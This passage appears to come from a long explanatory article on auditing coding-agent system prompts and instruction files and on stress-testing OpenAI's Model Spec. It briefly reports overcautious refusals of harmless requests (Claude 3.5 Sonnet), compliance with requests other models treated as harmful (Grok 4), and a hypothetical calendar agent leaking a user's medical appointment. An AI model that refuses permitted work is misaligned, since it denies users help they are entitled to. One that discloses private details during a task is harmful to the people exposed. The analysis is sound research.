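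Mason meant to stop each series when three models in a row advised against another pass. For Claude Code, this happened after the tenth pass. Those ten passes give little reason to trust the models' advice. The sixth pass added only 5 findings, but the seventh added 20. The ninth model added 14 and then advised stopping. Yet Mason ended the Codex CLI and Gemini CLI series the first time a model advised stopping. The same policy would have ended the Claude Code series two passes early and lost 22 of its 116 findings. The short lists for the other two agents may therefore partly reflect a shorter search.

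### What Mason withdrew

The first version of the study, from March 2026, made stronger claims than its records supported. Mason corrected three of them in October 2026, after an outside review and a check of the stored data. One was the claim that the stopping rule had been applied to all three prompts.

Another correction concerns how the 152 findings were checked. Language models can invent faults, and the first version said that a person had reviewed every finding and that several models had confirmed one another's results. Mason had read the findings while sorting them but had not recorded a verdict on any. The models could not have confirmed one another's results because each had instructions not to repeat what the others found. As a result, no figure exists for precision, the share of the 152 reported faults that are real.

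The claim that different models find different kinds of fault also needs correction, because the instructions alone could explain the variety. Kimi K2.5, for example, concentrated on the exhaustion of money and computing resources, while GLM 4.7 looked at data integrity, but each model had to avoid a growing list of faults already found, which would lead any reviewer to something new. Testing whether the variety came from the models would require running one model ten times under the same instructions, and also changing the order of the models. Mason estimated that the single-model run would cost less than a dollar but had not yet done it.

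Mason also links the kind of fault in a prompt to how the prompt was built. Claude Code's prompt is one long document that grew by additions, and its contradictions lie where subsystems meet. Google's developers assemble Gemini CLI's prompt from modules, and its worst reported faults lie in the gaps between them. Codex CLI's prompt is short and simple, and it drew the mildest complaints. This pattern is familiar in software engineering, where separate teams write separate parts and nobody tests them together. Mason now calls the relationship a hypothesis. It may well be right, but there is only one prompt of each type, the longest is about six times the length of the shortest, and Claude Code received far more scrutiny than the others.

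Three tensions that Mason found in all three prompts depend less on that comparison. Each prompt tells the agent to keep going until the task is done, but also to ask before acting on an unclear request. Each names several sources of authority, such as configuration files and user messages, without fully settling which takes priority. Each also has modes that change the rules, without always stating which ordinary rules still apply. An auditor of a fourth coding agent could sensibly start by checking for these tensions.

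### A reported fault in Gemini CLI

Mason relies most on the other alarming finding about Gemini CLI, a fault that the method found and the vendor then confirmed. It concerns `save_memory`, a feature that lets users store lasting preferences, such as a favourite programming language. When a conversation grows too long, Gemini CLI has a model summarise the older part in a fixed format. The instructions for that summary describe it as the agent's only memory of the past. The format has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concluded that summarising the conversation was guaranteed to delete them.

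This is a reasonable reading of the two instructions, and a fault like this can go unnoticed because the memory tool and the summary instructions each look fine separately. But the conclusion holds only if the preferences are stored only in the conversation, and apparently they aren't. Gemini CLI's *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)* explains that the tool writes each fact to a file, GEMINI.md, in the user's home directory. According to Gemini CLI's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, the program sends the contents of that file to the model with every prompt.

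Outside readings of the program's code agree with the documentation. *Dive into Context Engineering*, which examines an earlier revision, finds that the program puts saved memories in the system prompt and rebuilds that prompt whenever it starts a chat, including the restart after a compression. *Gemini CLI — Context Compression*, a later analysis by sam-saffron-jarvis last updated in March 2026, shows that compression summarizes only the older part of the conversation and keeps roughly the latest 30% word for word. In that version, the summary format also has a field for constraints and preferences that the user has set. Compression would therefore leave a saved preference in the system prompt.

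Gemini CLI's *Manage context and memory* warns that if users edit GEMINI.md by hand during a session, the agent won't see the changes until they reload the file. If a preference saved mid-session has the same delay, compression could temporarily remove it from the agent's context, though it would still be in the file for the next session. This could be tested by saving a preference, forcing a compression with `/compress` and asking the agent what it remembers.

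The vendor's confirmation is also weaker than it sounds. Google's engineers had reported and fixed a bug in which compression repeated endlessly. Their fix changed the order of the steps and cut long content, and Mason notes that they never mentioned saved preferences when discussing the code. Mason thinks they fixed the symptom and left the underlying fault in place, but the simpler explanation is that they fixed a different bug.

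So one of the 14 findings with the highest grade, the one that seemed best supported, is probably wrong or at least greatly overstated. One case isn't enough to calculate the missing precision figure, but it does show how this type of error arises. The reader had the text of the instructions but not the program that decides what the model receives. An auditor who reports that two instructions interact badly should check that program before calling the failure guaranteed.

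### Comparing one version with the next

Developers revise these prompts often and want to avoid repeating the whole analysis after each edit. An ordinary text comparison marks every changed line, including lines that were only reformatted. Mason instead converts each version into an abstract syntax tree, the branching structure compilers use to represent programs. The prompt is the root, its sections are the branches, and each section divides into paragraphs, lists, direct commands and code samples.

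Each item in the tree has two fingerprints. One depends only on its type, its depth and its place among its neighbours. The other depends on its content. Comparing the fingerprints across two versions sorts the items into four groups:

- modified, if the position matches but the content differs
- moved, if the content matches but the position differs
- added, if the item exists only in the new version
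- removed, if it exists only in the old one

Adding a paragraph near the top of a section pushes the later ones down a place, so they count as moved even though nobody edited them. If an editor also rewords one of those later paragraphs, neither of its fingerprints will match the previous version.

Mason used the method to compare the prompts in versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71 of Claude Code. The parser recognised no sections in the earlier prompt and 12 in the later one. It could not assign a role to 29% of the items in the earlier prompt, compared with 1% in the later one. A new section on memory made up a quarter of the later prompt. The share devoted to tool definitions fell from 35% to 13%, because Anthropic had moved many of them from the prompt text to a separate part of the request that Claude Code sends to the model.

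That last change could mislead an auditor who reads only the prompt. At least nine of the 13 overlaps in the older version were between a general rule and a tool description. With the descriptions moved elsewhere, the auditor will see only one half of each pair and may think the duplication is gone.

Comparing versions of the instructions can narrow the search to pairs of blocks in which at least one has changed, though it can't find the contradictions themselves. Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions over five days in March 2026 and found that, within a version, only the section on the user's environment varied, in details such as the date and the working directory. One audit per version should therefore cover the standing instructions, at least for this agent.

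A simpler tool may be enough for prompts that developers publish as plain text. Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's published prompts for the Claude chat assistant into separate files and store them in git, the version-control program, under invented dates. He then used GitHub's ordinary view of changes to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and wrote detailed notes on the differences.

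### Eight files that depend on one another

AEGIS would take more work to check than any of the three prompts. Each of its seven agents, which Calboreanu calls lanes, has its own instruction file, and an eighth file holds their shared rules for creating and updating tickets. The eight files total 7,152 lines. Split into blocks as long as those in Claude Code's prompt, they would make about 270 blocks and 36,000 distinct pairs. Applying five rules to every pair would take about 180,000 checks before any filtering.

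Calboreanu used whole files and a checklist instead. In each round, one to three Claude agents read the files from top to bottom, in a fresh session, and checked seven things:

1. whether version numbers agree within and across files
2. whether agents that exchange data use the same field names and formats
3. which agents may create, comment on or move tickets in Jira
4. whether labels follow the shared ticket rules
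5. whether every list of agents includes all seven
6. whether schedules agree
7. whether any file contradicts itself

The agents reported each defect with its exact line. The defects were then repaired, and a text search confirmed each repair before the next round. After nine rounds, the total was 51 defects.

| Round | Files read together | Defects found | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | Old version numbers, removed features, a missing seventh agent |
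| 2 | 1 | 8 | References to a discontinued fallback procedure |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 | Misleading explanations |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 | Timing and field names |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 | Labels and ticket status |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | An outdated entry in a change log |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | Formulas and permissions that differ between agents |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | A field name that differs between two agents |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | None |

Calboreanu sorted the defects into seven categories after the audit.

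| Category | Defects | Rounds in which they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Stale references to Jira | 12 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Version drift | 9 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Misleading text | 8 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Seventh agent left out | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Gaps in labels or shared ticket rules | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Mismatched data formats between agents | 5 | 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| Formulas or timings that disagree | 4 | 2, 4, 6, 7 |

A panel of language models later relabelled 18 of the defects. Its labels matched most of Calboreanu's categories but matched the severity grades less often.

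Two changes to the system account for 19 of the 51 defects. The developers had removed the second agent's power to create Jira tickets, but references to the old arrangement remained elsewhere. They had also added a seventh agent on March 31, 2026, just before the audit began, and some passages still described a pipeline of six. Finding most of these defects doesn't require nine rounds, because a developer can search all the files for whatever a change affects after making it. Part of this work is already automated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) mentions existing tools that detect outdated references in documentation, and the researchers Treude and Baltes have applied one of them to AI instruction files.

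Text searches are less useful for finding misleading explanations, where every name is correct but the sentence is still wrong. In rounds 6 to 8, the agents kept finding inconsistencies that the searches had missed.

### The field that two agents named differently

Calboreanu considers the defect from round 8 the most consequential in practice. The third agent in the pipeline wrote a ticket's priority into a field called `priority_score`, but the fourth agent's instructions were to read it from `fix_priority`. If the fourth agent looked for the missing field, it might have sorted an empty list and continued without an error. Both agents now use `priority_score`.

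Reading one file at a time can't reveal mismatches of this type, because each file makes sense on its own. The auditing agents found all five in round 4 or later, when they had begun to compare the files of agents that exchange data. This limit of single-file reading is the best-supported lesson of the study, and it follows more from logic than from the data.

Reading the files together isn't enough. The agents had all eight files in rounds 6 and 7 and still missed the mismatch, though it was plainly visible in both rounds. A checklist item about matching field names didn't prevent this either. For data that agents exchange, listing the fields each agent writes and reads and having a program compare the lists would probably be more reliable.

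### Why the falling numbers prove little

The number of faults found per round fell from 15 to zero. Calboreanu reports that the decline is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but treats the p-value as approximate because the rounds aren't independent. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the system has run out of faults, since the counts would probably fall for almost any auditor who removes each fault after finding it.

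The audit's scope widened while the number of defects fell overall. The agents read single files in the first two rounds, small groups of files in the next three, and all the files together from round 6 on. A rise in the count could therefore mean that the agents were finding existing defects they couldn't see before. Calboreanu gives this explanation for the rises in round 3 (from 8 defects to 12) and round 5 (from 2 to 8).

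Repairs may also have created or exposed faults. Removing the `fallback_enabled` setting from the second agent's configuration in round 5 made an entry in the change log wrong, and the auditing agents reported that entry in round 6. A third possibility is chance, since a language model can notice a fault on one reading and miss it on the next. Calboreanu never ran the same round twice, so the data can't separate these explanations.

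The last four rounds are the easiest to compare because each covered all eight files. They found 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, so the count did not fall steadily. Round 7 extended the reading to change logs and example data.

The study's biggest gap is the lack of a control in which the agents read all eight files together once, at the start, with the full checklist. Such a pass might have found 45 of the 51 defects, or it might have found 20. Calboreanu acknowledges that nobody ran one and doesn't claim that it would have been inadequate. Without that control, we can't tell from this audit's nine rounds how many another audit would need. Outsiders would struggle to run the control on the same material because the AEGIS files contain customers' information and aren't public. They do have an anonymised list of the defects and a small artificial specification on which to try the method.

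### When to stop

Calboreanu stopped after one full pass with no findings but recommends that others wait for two in a row. If a single pass has a one-in-three chance of missing a serious fault, for example, two independent passes have only a one-in-nine chance of both missing it.

The same model with the same checklist can overlook the same thing each time. In a later test on the artificial specification, one vendor's model missed a planted fault in all three of its runs. A second pass by that model would have increased confidence without adding much information, so it seems better to give the second pass to a model from another developer, or to a person. The checklist should also stay fixed from the first round, with all the files loaded together, as Calboreanu now advises. Otherwise an early pass may find nothing only because the auditor was not yet looking in the right place.

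## How are missing rules found?

An auditor can find a contradiction by comparing passages, but can't find a missing rule that way. Suppose a project's instruction file requires a coding agent to run the tests before finishing, but has no rule for a test that was already failing when the agent started. Every sentence in the file can be clear and consistent with the others, so rereading it won't help much. The auditor needs a source outside the file to identify what it should cover.

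In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) precisely define missing and ambiguous rules in the standards for 5G mobile networks. These standards formally define the messages machines may send each other, but describe in ordinary English how the receiver should respond. For each message and each state the receiver can be in, the researchers count the outcomes the text allows. If there is exactly one, the text settles the case. If there are none, the text has a gap and needs a new rule. If there are two or more, the text has a "fork", where a rule applies but its wording permits incompatible responses and needs tightening.

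A network can tell a base station to release some of a phone's data sessions, but the standard has no rule for a request that includes a session that has already ended. One implementation skips that session and releases the others, while another disconnects the phone entirely. A reader will notice the gap only by imagining that request arriving after a session has ended, and there are too many combinations of messages and moments to try them all.

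Simply asking a capable model to find gaps produces many false ones. Dang and colleagues gave whole standards to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and let them work as they liked. Only 46% of the 530 findings were genuine. In another 35%, the models mistook freedom the standard deliberately allows for an oversight. In one case, a model reported a rule as missing while quoting the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator.

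Results were better when a program asked a smaller model about one step at a time: what triggers it, what it changes, what order the steps may take and whether something must eventually happen. Experts or a review of existing code supported 185 of the 197 resulting proposals. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the checks differed. Neither rate measures how many gaps the models missed, because nobody has a complete list. Three models that followed the step-by-step procedure agreed on only 5% to 17% of their findings, so a single model probably misses a lot.

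An AI agent's instructions rarely come with a formal list of everything that can happen. Without one, an auditor can use a checklist of parts that every specification should have, requirements gathered from similar prompts and past failures, or an analysis that starts from the harm the agent could do.

### Checklists of required parts

Zietsman's study checks 34 AGENTS.md files for five "principles". A file scores 1 for each principle it states explicitly, 0.5 for each it only implies and 0 for each it omits, so the maximum is 5.

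| Principle | What the file should contain | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gate | A check the agent must complete, with evidence, before anyone accepts its output | 0.70 |
| Scope boundary | What the agent must not do, and how it should respond at the edge of its task | 0.60 |
| Assessment rubric | Criteria the agent can use to judge its own output | 0.60 |
| Success definition | What a complete and correct result looks like | 0.57 |
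| Data classification | Which kinds of information need different handling | 0.34 |

For success definition, "Help the user with their coding questions" would score 0 and "Analyse the codebase and provide your findings" would score 0.5. The file might get full marks if it required a finding for every changed file, with a severity and a line number.

Three language models independently scored every file on a five-point scale, and the mean total was 2.81. Their averages differed widely, with 2.24 from Claude Opus 4.6, 2.51 from OpenAI's Codex and 3.68 from Google's Gemini. Claude scored half of the files below 2.5, while Gemini scored only 15% that low. All three models ranked data classification last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the totals, at least at the bottom. The most clear-cut fault, the broken pointer in the mcp-go project's file, can be found without scoring.

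The headline result is that 37% of the scores fall below the threshold for structural completeness. However, Zietsman's protocol sets that threshold at 3.0, while the results use 2.5. Totals move in steps of 0.5, so the choice determines whether scores of exactly 2.5 count as below the threshold. The overall median is 2.5. If it covers all 102 scores (34 files, three evaluators), at least 52 of them are below 3.0, and the headline figure should be 51% or more under the protocol's threshold.

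The discussion doesn't match the table of results either. It names scope boundary as the strongest principle and the assessment rubric as the second weakest, but in the table the strongest is quality gate and the second weakest is success definition.

Zietsman's own file had the highest score, 4.67. Zietsman discloses this and notes that the evaluators didn't know who wrote the file. But anyone who draws up a checklist is likely to include its items in their own file, so the score is weak evidence that the checklist picks out good files.

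The mathematical justification is also weak. Zietsman infers from Rice's theorem that a prompt needs a definition of success, but this doesn't follow. The theorem, from 1953, states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This holds even when the property is well defined, so if anything the theorem limits what a definition of success can achieve. The advice is still sensible, since nobody can check a result against a standard that doesn't exist.

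A rule missing from the file may exist elsewhere. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a larger survey of such files, found instructions about security in 14.8% of them and about performance in 14.5%, but suggests that developers may handle both through code review or automated scans. In a collection of 12,110 rule files for the Cursor editor, only about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security, according to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026). Such low figures don't prove that developers have no security rules, but they are a reason to ask the developers where those rules are.

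Zietsman didn't test whether agents perform worse with low-scoring files. Until someone does, the checklist seems more useful as a set of questions than as a grade. An agent that handles customer records probably needs rules on data classification, while one that only formats code may not. Another checklist, PromptQ's *The Seven Principles of Agentic Coordination* (2026), explicitly ties the required level of detail to the system's risk.

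### Requirements from similar prompts and from failures

A general checklist won't include a requirement as specific as telling a travel assistant to mention visa rules. In experiments first published in May 2025, researchers used three sources to collect requirements of this kind for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code.

- Existing prompts, including some published by Anthropic and Google, supplied 21 of the final 60 requirements.
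- Brainstorming supplied 14. GPT-4o listed behaviours whose absence would frustrate users.
- Error analysis supplied 25. GPT-4o criticised responses from smaller models and turned its criticisms into requirements.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had about 40 candidates for each task. They discarded the overly specific ones and asked three people with suitable backgrounds to choose up to ten important requirements each. They kept every requirement that at least one person chose, which left 20 per task. Keeping requirements that only one reviewer chose makes sense when the aim is to find gaps, because they may still matter to some users.

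Twenty-four of the 60 requirements were conditional, meaning they apply only in certain cases, such as a warning about weather that could close an attraction. Only 3 of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional. An auditor who relies only on comparable prompts would miss most rules for special cases, because the writers of those prompts tended to leave them out too.

To measure compliance, the researchers had one model write a checking procedure for each requirement, as a short program or as steps for another model to follow. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. The requirements have had less scrutiny. Models proposed nearly two-thirds of them, the reviewers came from the researchers' own contacts, and no users of a real service took part.

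Developers usually discover missing requirements by reading responses until something looks wrong. A response reveals a particular gap only if the requirement is relevant, the model violates it and the developer notices, so the chance of discovery is the product of those three probabilities. If a requirement is relevant to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those cases and the developer always notices, each response has a 10% chance of revealing the gap. The developer then has to read 29 responses for a 95% chance of discovering it, or 59 if they notice only half of the violations.

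### Starting from possible harm

Error analysis depends on failures that have already happened, at least in a test. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft, can be used before anything has failed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. For every action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe and look for what could cause each one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that the method can expose accidents in which every component works as intended.

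*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from combining access to one event with a message about another, even though no tool malfunctions.

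Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, what each person values and how the agent could damage it. The user values privacy, so a disclosure is a loss, as is a late notice to the other attendees, who value timely news. Emails may therefore contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about any change.

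The four types of unsafe action from STPA can be used to test those two requirements.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example with the calendar agent's emails | Do the two requirements cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A meeting moves and nobody tells Bob | Yes |
| Taken when it should not be | An email reveals the medical appointment | Yes |
| Wrong time or order | The agent announces a new time before the calendar accepts it | Partly |
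| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent negotiates a new time with a colleague for days | No |

The last row shows a gap that a reader could easily miss in two short, sensible rules. Doshi and colleagues offer these rules only as examples, and they also mention risks that neither rule addresses, such as deleting an important event or moving a high-priority meeting. A hazard analysis protects against only the losses that someone thought to list.

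The paper is a short proposal and doesn't measure how many gaps the method finds. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that STPA identified causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss, but it demonstrates this on only one published scenario. The output can also be too general to use. For example, one constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. Nobody could check this without first agreeing on how to measure those capabilities.

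STPA is laborious, so researchers have begun to give parts of it to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with a specific danger or explain why none applies, so it can't skip one. However, a model also lists the controllers and actions, and any action it leaves out gets no slots. The tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe actions per system, which leaves a lot for people to review.

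Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. Two stronger models working together recovered all eight principles for governing such a tool, including keeping a log of every model call, while a weaker pair recovered three. This is only modest evidence that the tool can discover missing rules, because the principles were already in its instructions and a program counted each one as recovered if certain wording appeared. However, a version without any principles in its instructions raised even more hazards of this kind, so the models weren't just repeating what they had been told.

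### What models do when a rule is missing

Any of these methods can produce a long list of missing rules, many of which the model may already follow. In the experiments with 60 requirements, the researchers systematically varied which ones appeared in the prompt, and the models met 41.1% of those left out.

| Kind of requirement | Share filled in when unstated |
|---|---|
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
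| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From error analysis | 21.5% |

Developers therefore tend to write down what models would do anyway. The figure for error analysis is low partly because those requirements came from models' mistakes, though.

"Filled in" seems to be a stricter standard than meeting a requirement in an average response. In two later tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time, but the researchers counted only 25.1% of those requirements as filled in. In the original three tasks, leaving a requirement unstated reduced compliance by 22.6% on average.

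When the model or prompt changed, unstated requirements were about twice as likely as stated ones to have a marked drop in compliance, sometimes of more than 20%. A developer may therefore see no problem from a missing rule until the next model update.

The models in the main experiments are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The same researchers found a similar pattern in the two later tasks and with a newer reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) provides related evidence from another group. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 378 short programming tasks, each in its original form and with one or more requirements removed. Claude's first-attempt success rate fell from 79.7% to 39.1% when requirements were removed. The tests still checked the original requirements, so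 some of these failures were reasonable answers to an incomplete question.

Their results on repeated attempts are more useful to auditors. In 50% to 66% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model, all ten attempts behaved identically in the tests. Some of these were consistently right, but for GPT-4.1 mini, 32.3% of the incomplete tasks led to a single wrong interpretation. Variation between responses is a reason to look for a missing rule, but consistent responses don't show that the rules are complete.

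### Which gaps are worth filling

Adding missing rules can make a model less likely to follow the others. When the researchers stated one requirement at a time, models followed it 98.7% of the time. When they stated 19 together, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o almost stopped using analogies and examples when explaining code, although the prompt still asked for them. About 11% of the pairs of requirements conflicted, meaning that adding one reduced compliance with the other by more than 5%. For instance, explaining code to a beginner conflicted with describing its error handling.

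The researchers then tried programs that rewrite a prompt automatically and keep the versions that perform best. Two programs that checked versions against the full list of requirements improved compliance by an average of 4.8 percentage points. One did so by choosing which requirements to leave out, dropping about half and shortening the prompts by more than 40%. The other checked every requirement separately as it rewrote the text, but on the code task an ordinary optimiser with the same budget came within 0.2 points of it. The gain is modest and comes from a single model, Llama 3.3, that was weak at following long lists.

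Removing a rule can correct an answer. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem, then solved it after a detail was removed. In nine of them, a stated limit had led the model to write a faulty optimisation, and without that limit it wrote a simpler program that worked. All 54 cases were selected because the removal helped, so they don't show how often removing details helps. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites tests from ETH Zurich in which whole instruction files also tended to lower agents' success.

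Dang and colleagues report a gap only if the situation can actually arise and the possible responses differ observably. For AI agents, it makes sense to also require that the model doesn't already respond well without the rule. On the evidence so far, conditional requirements meet this third condition most often, and those that guard against serious harm should come first. The calendar agent's privacy rule meets all three conditions, but a rule telling a model to write product descriptions in English for an English-speaking shop probably doesn't.

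Developers should still test for requirements they leave out of the prompt, because the next model may not follow them unprompted. If the prompt's author wants the agent to use its own judgement, a short note saying so will stop later auditors from reporting the missing rule as a fault. If a single violation would be unacceptable, even a well-worded rule may not be enough. Doshi and colleagues propose a separate program that inspects each tool call and blocks any email containing information private to someone other than the recipient. This works only if private information is labelled, so someone still has to write the rules for labelling it.

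## How are conflicts between principles found in a developer's behaviour specification?

The principles in a developer's behaviour specification are much broader than a calendar agent's privacy rule, and two that look compatible can conflict when a particular request comes up. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should assume that users mean well, but they should also withhold detailed help that could hurt people. Both principles apply when someone asks about a toxic compound and mentions a research project. An auditor has to think of such requests to find the conflicts.

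*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce these requests in bulk. The researchers used language models to write hundreds of thousands of dilemmas, gave them to twelve models and selected those on which the answers differed most. They reasoned that models trained on similar principles should diverge sharply only if the principles are contradictory or unclear. They cite a 1992 method called query by committee, in which people label only the examples on which several models disagree. An adherence test such as SpecEval checks one principle at a time, so it is less likely to expose a conflict between two.

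Zhang did this work as a fellow in an Anthropic programme, and two of the four co-authors work at Anthropic. The specification they tested belongs to a competitor, OpenAI.

### Writing the dilemmas

The researchers started with 3,307 values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, that earlier research had extracted from real conversations with Claude. They sampled 150,000 pairs of these values. For each pair, a model wrote a question that an assistant couldn't answer without trading one value off against the other. The model then rewrote the question twice, so that the user leaned "extremely" towards the first value in one version and towards the second in the other.

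The researchers ended up with more than 410,000 questions out of a possible 450,000 (three versions of each of 150,000), and safety measures had blocked many of the attempts to generate high-risk scenarios. To select a diverse subset, they used a program that converted every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lay close together. Starting from a random question, the program repeatedly added the one farthest from all those already chosen, and stopped when the next candidate was within a distance of 0.4 of a chosen question. This left about 300,000.

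The filter is loose enough to keep similar questions. For example, two questions at about this distance both come from parents who have been offered start-up jobs with 70- to 80-hour weeks and are afraid of missing their children's childhood. One has a 12-year-old daughter and the other a 4-year-old. The researchers keep both questions because the answers might differ, but a specification that gives poor guidance on one almost certainly does so on the other. There are therefore many more troublesome scenarios than faults in the text.

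### Measuring disagreement

For each scenario, a model wrote two scales, one per value, each describing seven ways of answering, from extremely opposed to the value (0) to extremely in favour of it (6). A judge model, usually a Claude model, then read the twelve answers together and placed each one on both scales. Five of the answers came from OpenAI models, five from Claude models, and one each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

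The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations, so it is high when the models disagree about one value, even if they agree about the other. In a blog post on the study, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas and is considering charging its poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

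Suppose five models score 6, 5, 6, 1 and 2 for social equity on this question. The mean is 4, and the scores differ from it by 2, 1, 2, −3 and −2. The squares of these differences average 4.4, and the square root of 4.4 is about 2.1. The researchers treat a result of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, so this scenario qualifies.

If the standard deviation of the models' scores is 1.5, at least two models are 3 or more points apart. If g is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, every score lies within g/2 of the midpoint between them, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most g²/4. The average squared distance from the mean is no larger, because the mean is the point that minimises average squared distance. The standard deviation is therefore at most g/2, so it can be 1.5 only if g is at least 3.

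One model can differ sharply from the rest without producing a high standard deviation. If eleven models give the same score and the twelfth differs by 5 points, the standard deviation is only 1.4. A lone dissenter counts as high disagreement only if its score is at the opposite end of the scale from everyone else's. The researchers therefore looked for dissenters separately, by listing answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most such answers. Grok 4 often answered requests that the others treated as harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused requests that they treated as harmless.

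Of the 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a meaningful difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced high disagreement.

### The test on OpenAI's Model Spec

These figures show that models differ, but the differences might have nothing to do with any specification. To connect them to one, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the April 11, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. A judge model received the entire document, the question and one answer, and classified the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

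The researchers were most interested in scenarios where all five models failed, because if the models give different answers and none passes, there may be no answer that would pass.

| Scenarios | Share in which all five OpenAI models failed | Scenarios to read, on average, to find one such case |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 91 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% | 28 |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% | 20 |

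The share rose from 0.7% in the group of scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in the group with the most. The researchers describe the rate as 5 to 13 times higher in high-disagreement scenarios. The table gives ratios of only 3.3 and 4.6, so the figure of 13 presumably comes from comparing the two ends of the range.

Disagreement between models clearly helps an auditor decide what to read first, but it is far from enough to identify a fault. At least one OpenAI model passed in about 95% of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed most. The researchers also defined failure broadly, counting "ambiguous" verdicts as well as "non-compliant" ones.

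Requiring all five models to fail exaggerates the contrast too. If each answer independently had a 40% chance of failing, all five would fail in 1% of scenarios, and if the chance were 55%, all five would fail in 5%. A moderate increase in ordinary failures can look like a fivefold increase in impossible dilemmas. Models from one company don't fail independently, so these aren't estimates of the real rates. But hard questions would probably produce both more disagreement and more failures even if the specification were sound.

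The better evidence would be the flagged scenarios themselves, if they reveal faults that a reader can confirm in the text.

### Three conflicts and a case where everyone passed

Zhang and colleagues put the most stress on the conflict between the principle "Assume best intentions" and the restrictions in a section called "Stay in bounds". For example, a user might ask for information that carries some risk but could serve legitimate research. If the model helps, it may breach a safety rule, and if it refuses, it fails to assume good intentions. The researchers call this a fundamental logical inconsistency.

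OpenAI words the principle of good intentions to apply beyond the limits in "Stay in bounds", so those limits come first. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the document also lets the model give neutral facts without detailed instructions, which can satisfy both principles.

The scope of the restrictions is still unclear. They cover detailed steps for activities that "could harm people or property", which might include much ordinary advice on chemistry or power tools. When a model can't tell whether a restriction applies, two passages in the document conflict. The section on good intentions forbids refusing unless the chain of command requires it, which favours helping. The overview says to default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflict, which favours refusing. Both the good-intentions principle and the rule on hazardous information were at platform level,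 then the highest level of authority. Whether the model helps or refuses therefore depends on whether it interprets the case as lacking a clear prohibition or as a conflict between two principles.

Conflicts between rules in OpenAI's Model Spec depend partly on how OpenAI organised the document. According to thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version had a set of rules above and outside the chain of command, so a safety restriction in that set would presumably have prevailed automatically. The later version put all the rules inside the chain of command, where two rules can have equal rank.

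The second conflict concerns objectivity. In a question about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one OpenAI model emphasised fairness to poorer customers and another emphasised the market. The judge found that both had breached the principles of taking an objective point of view and not having an agenda. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly neutral position may not exist on such questions. Even if they are right, these two failures don't show that every answer would breach the principles. A model could set out the case for each policy and let the company choose, which neither model did.

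In the third case, all five OpenAI models agreed, refusing a user's request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The refusal is consistent with factual accuracy but conflicts with two other principles in the Model Spec, that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The researchers compare the request to an example in the document where a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without moralising.

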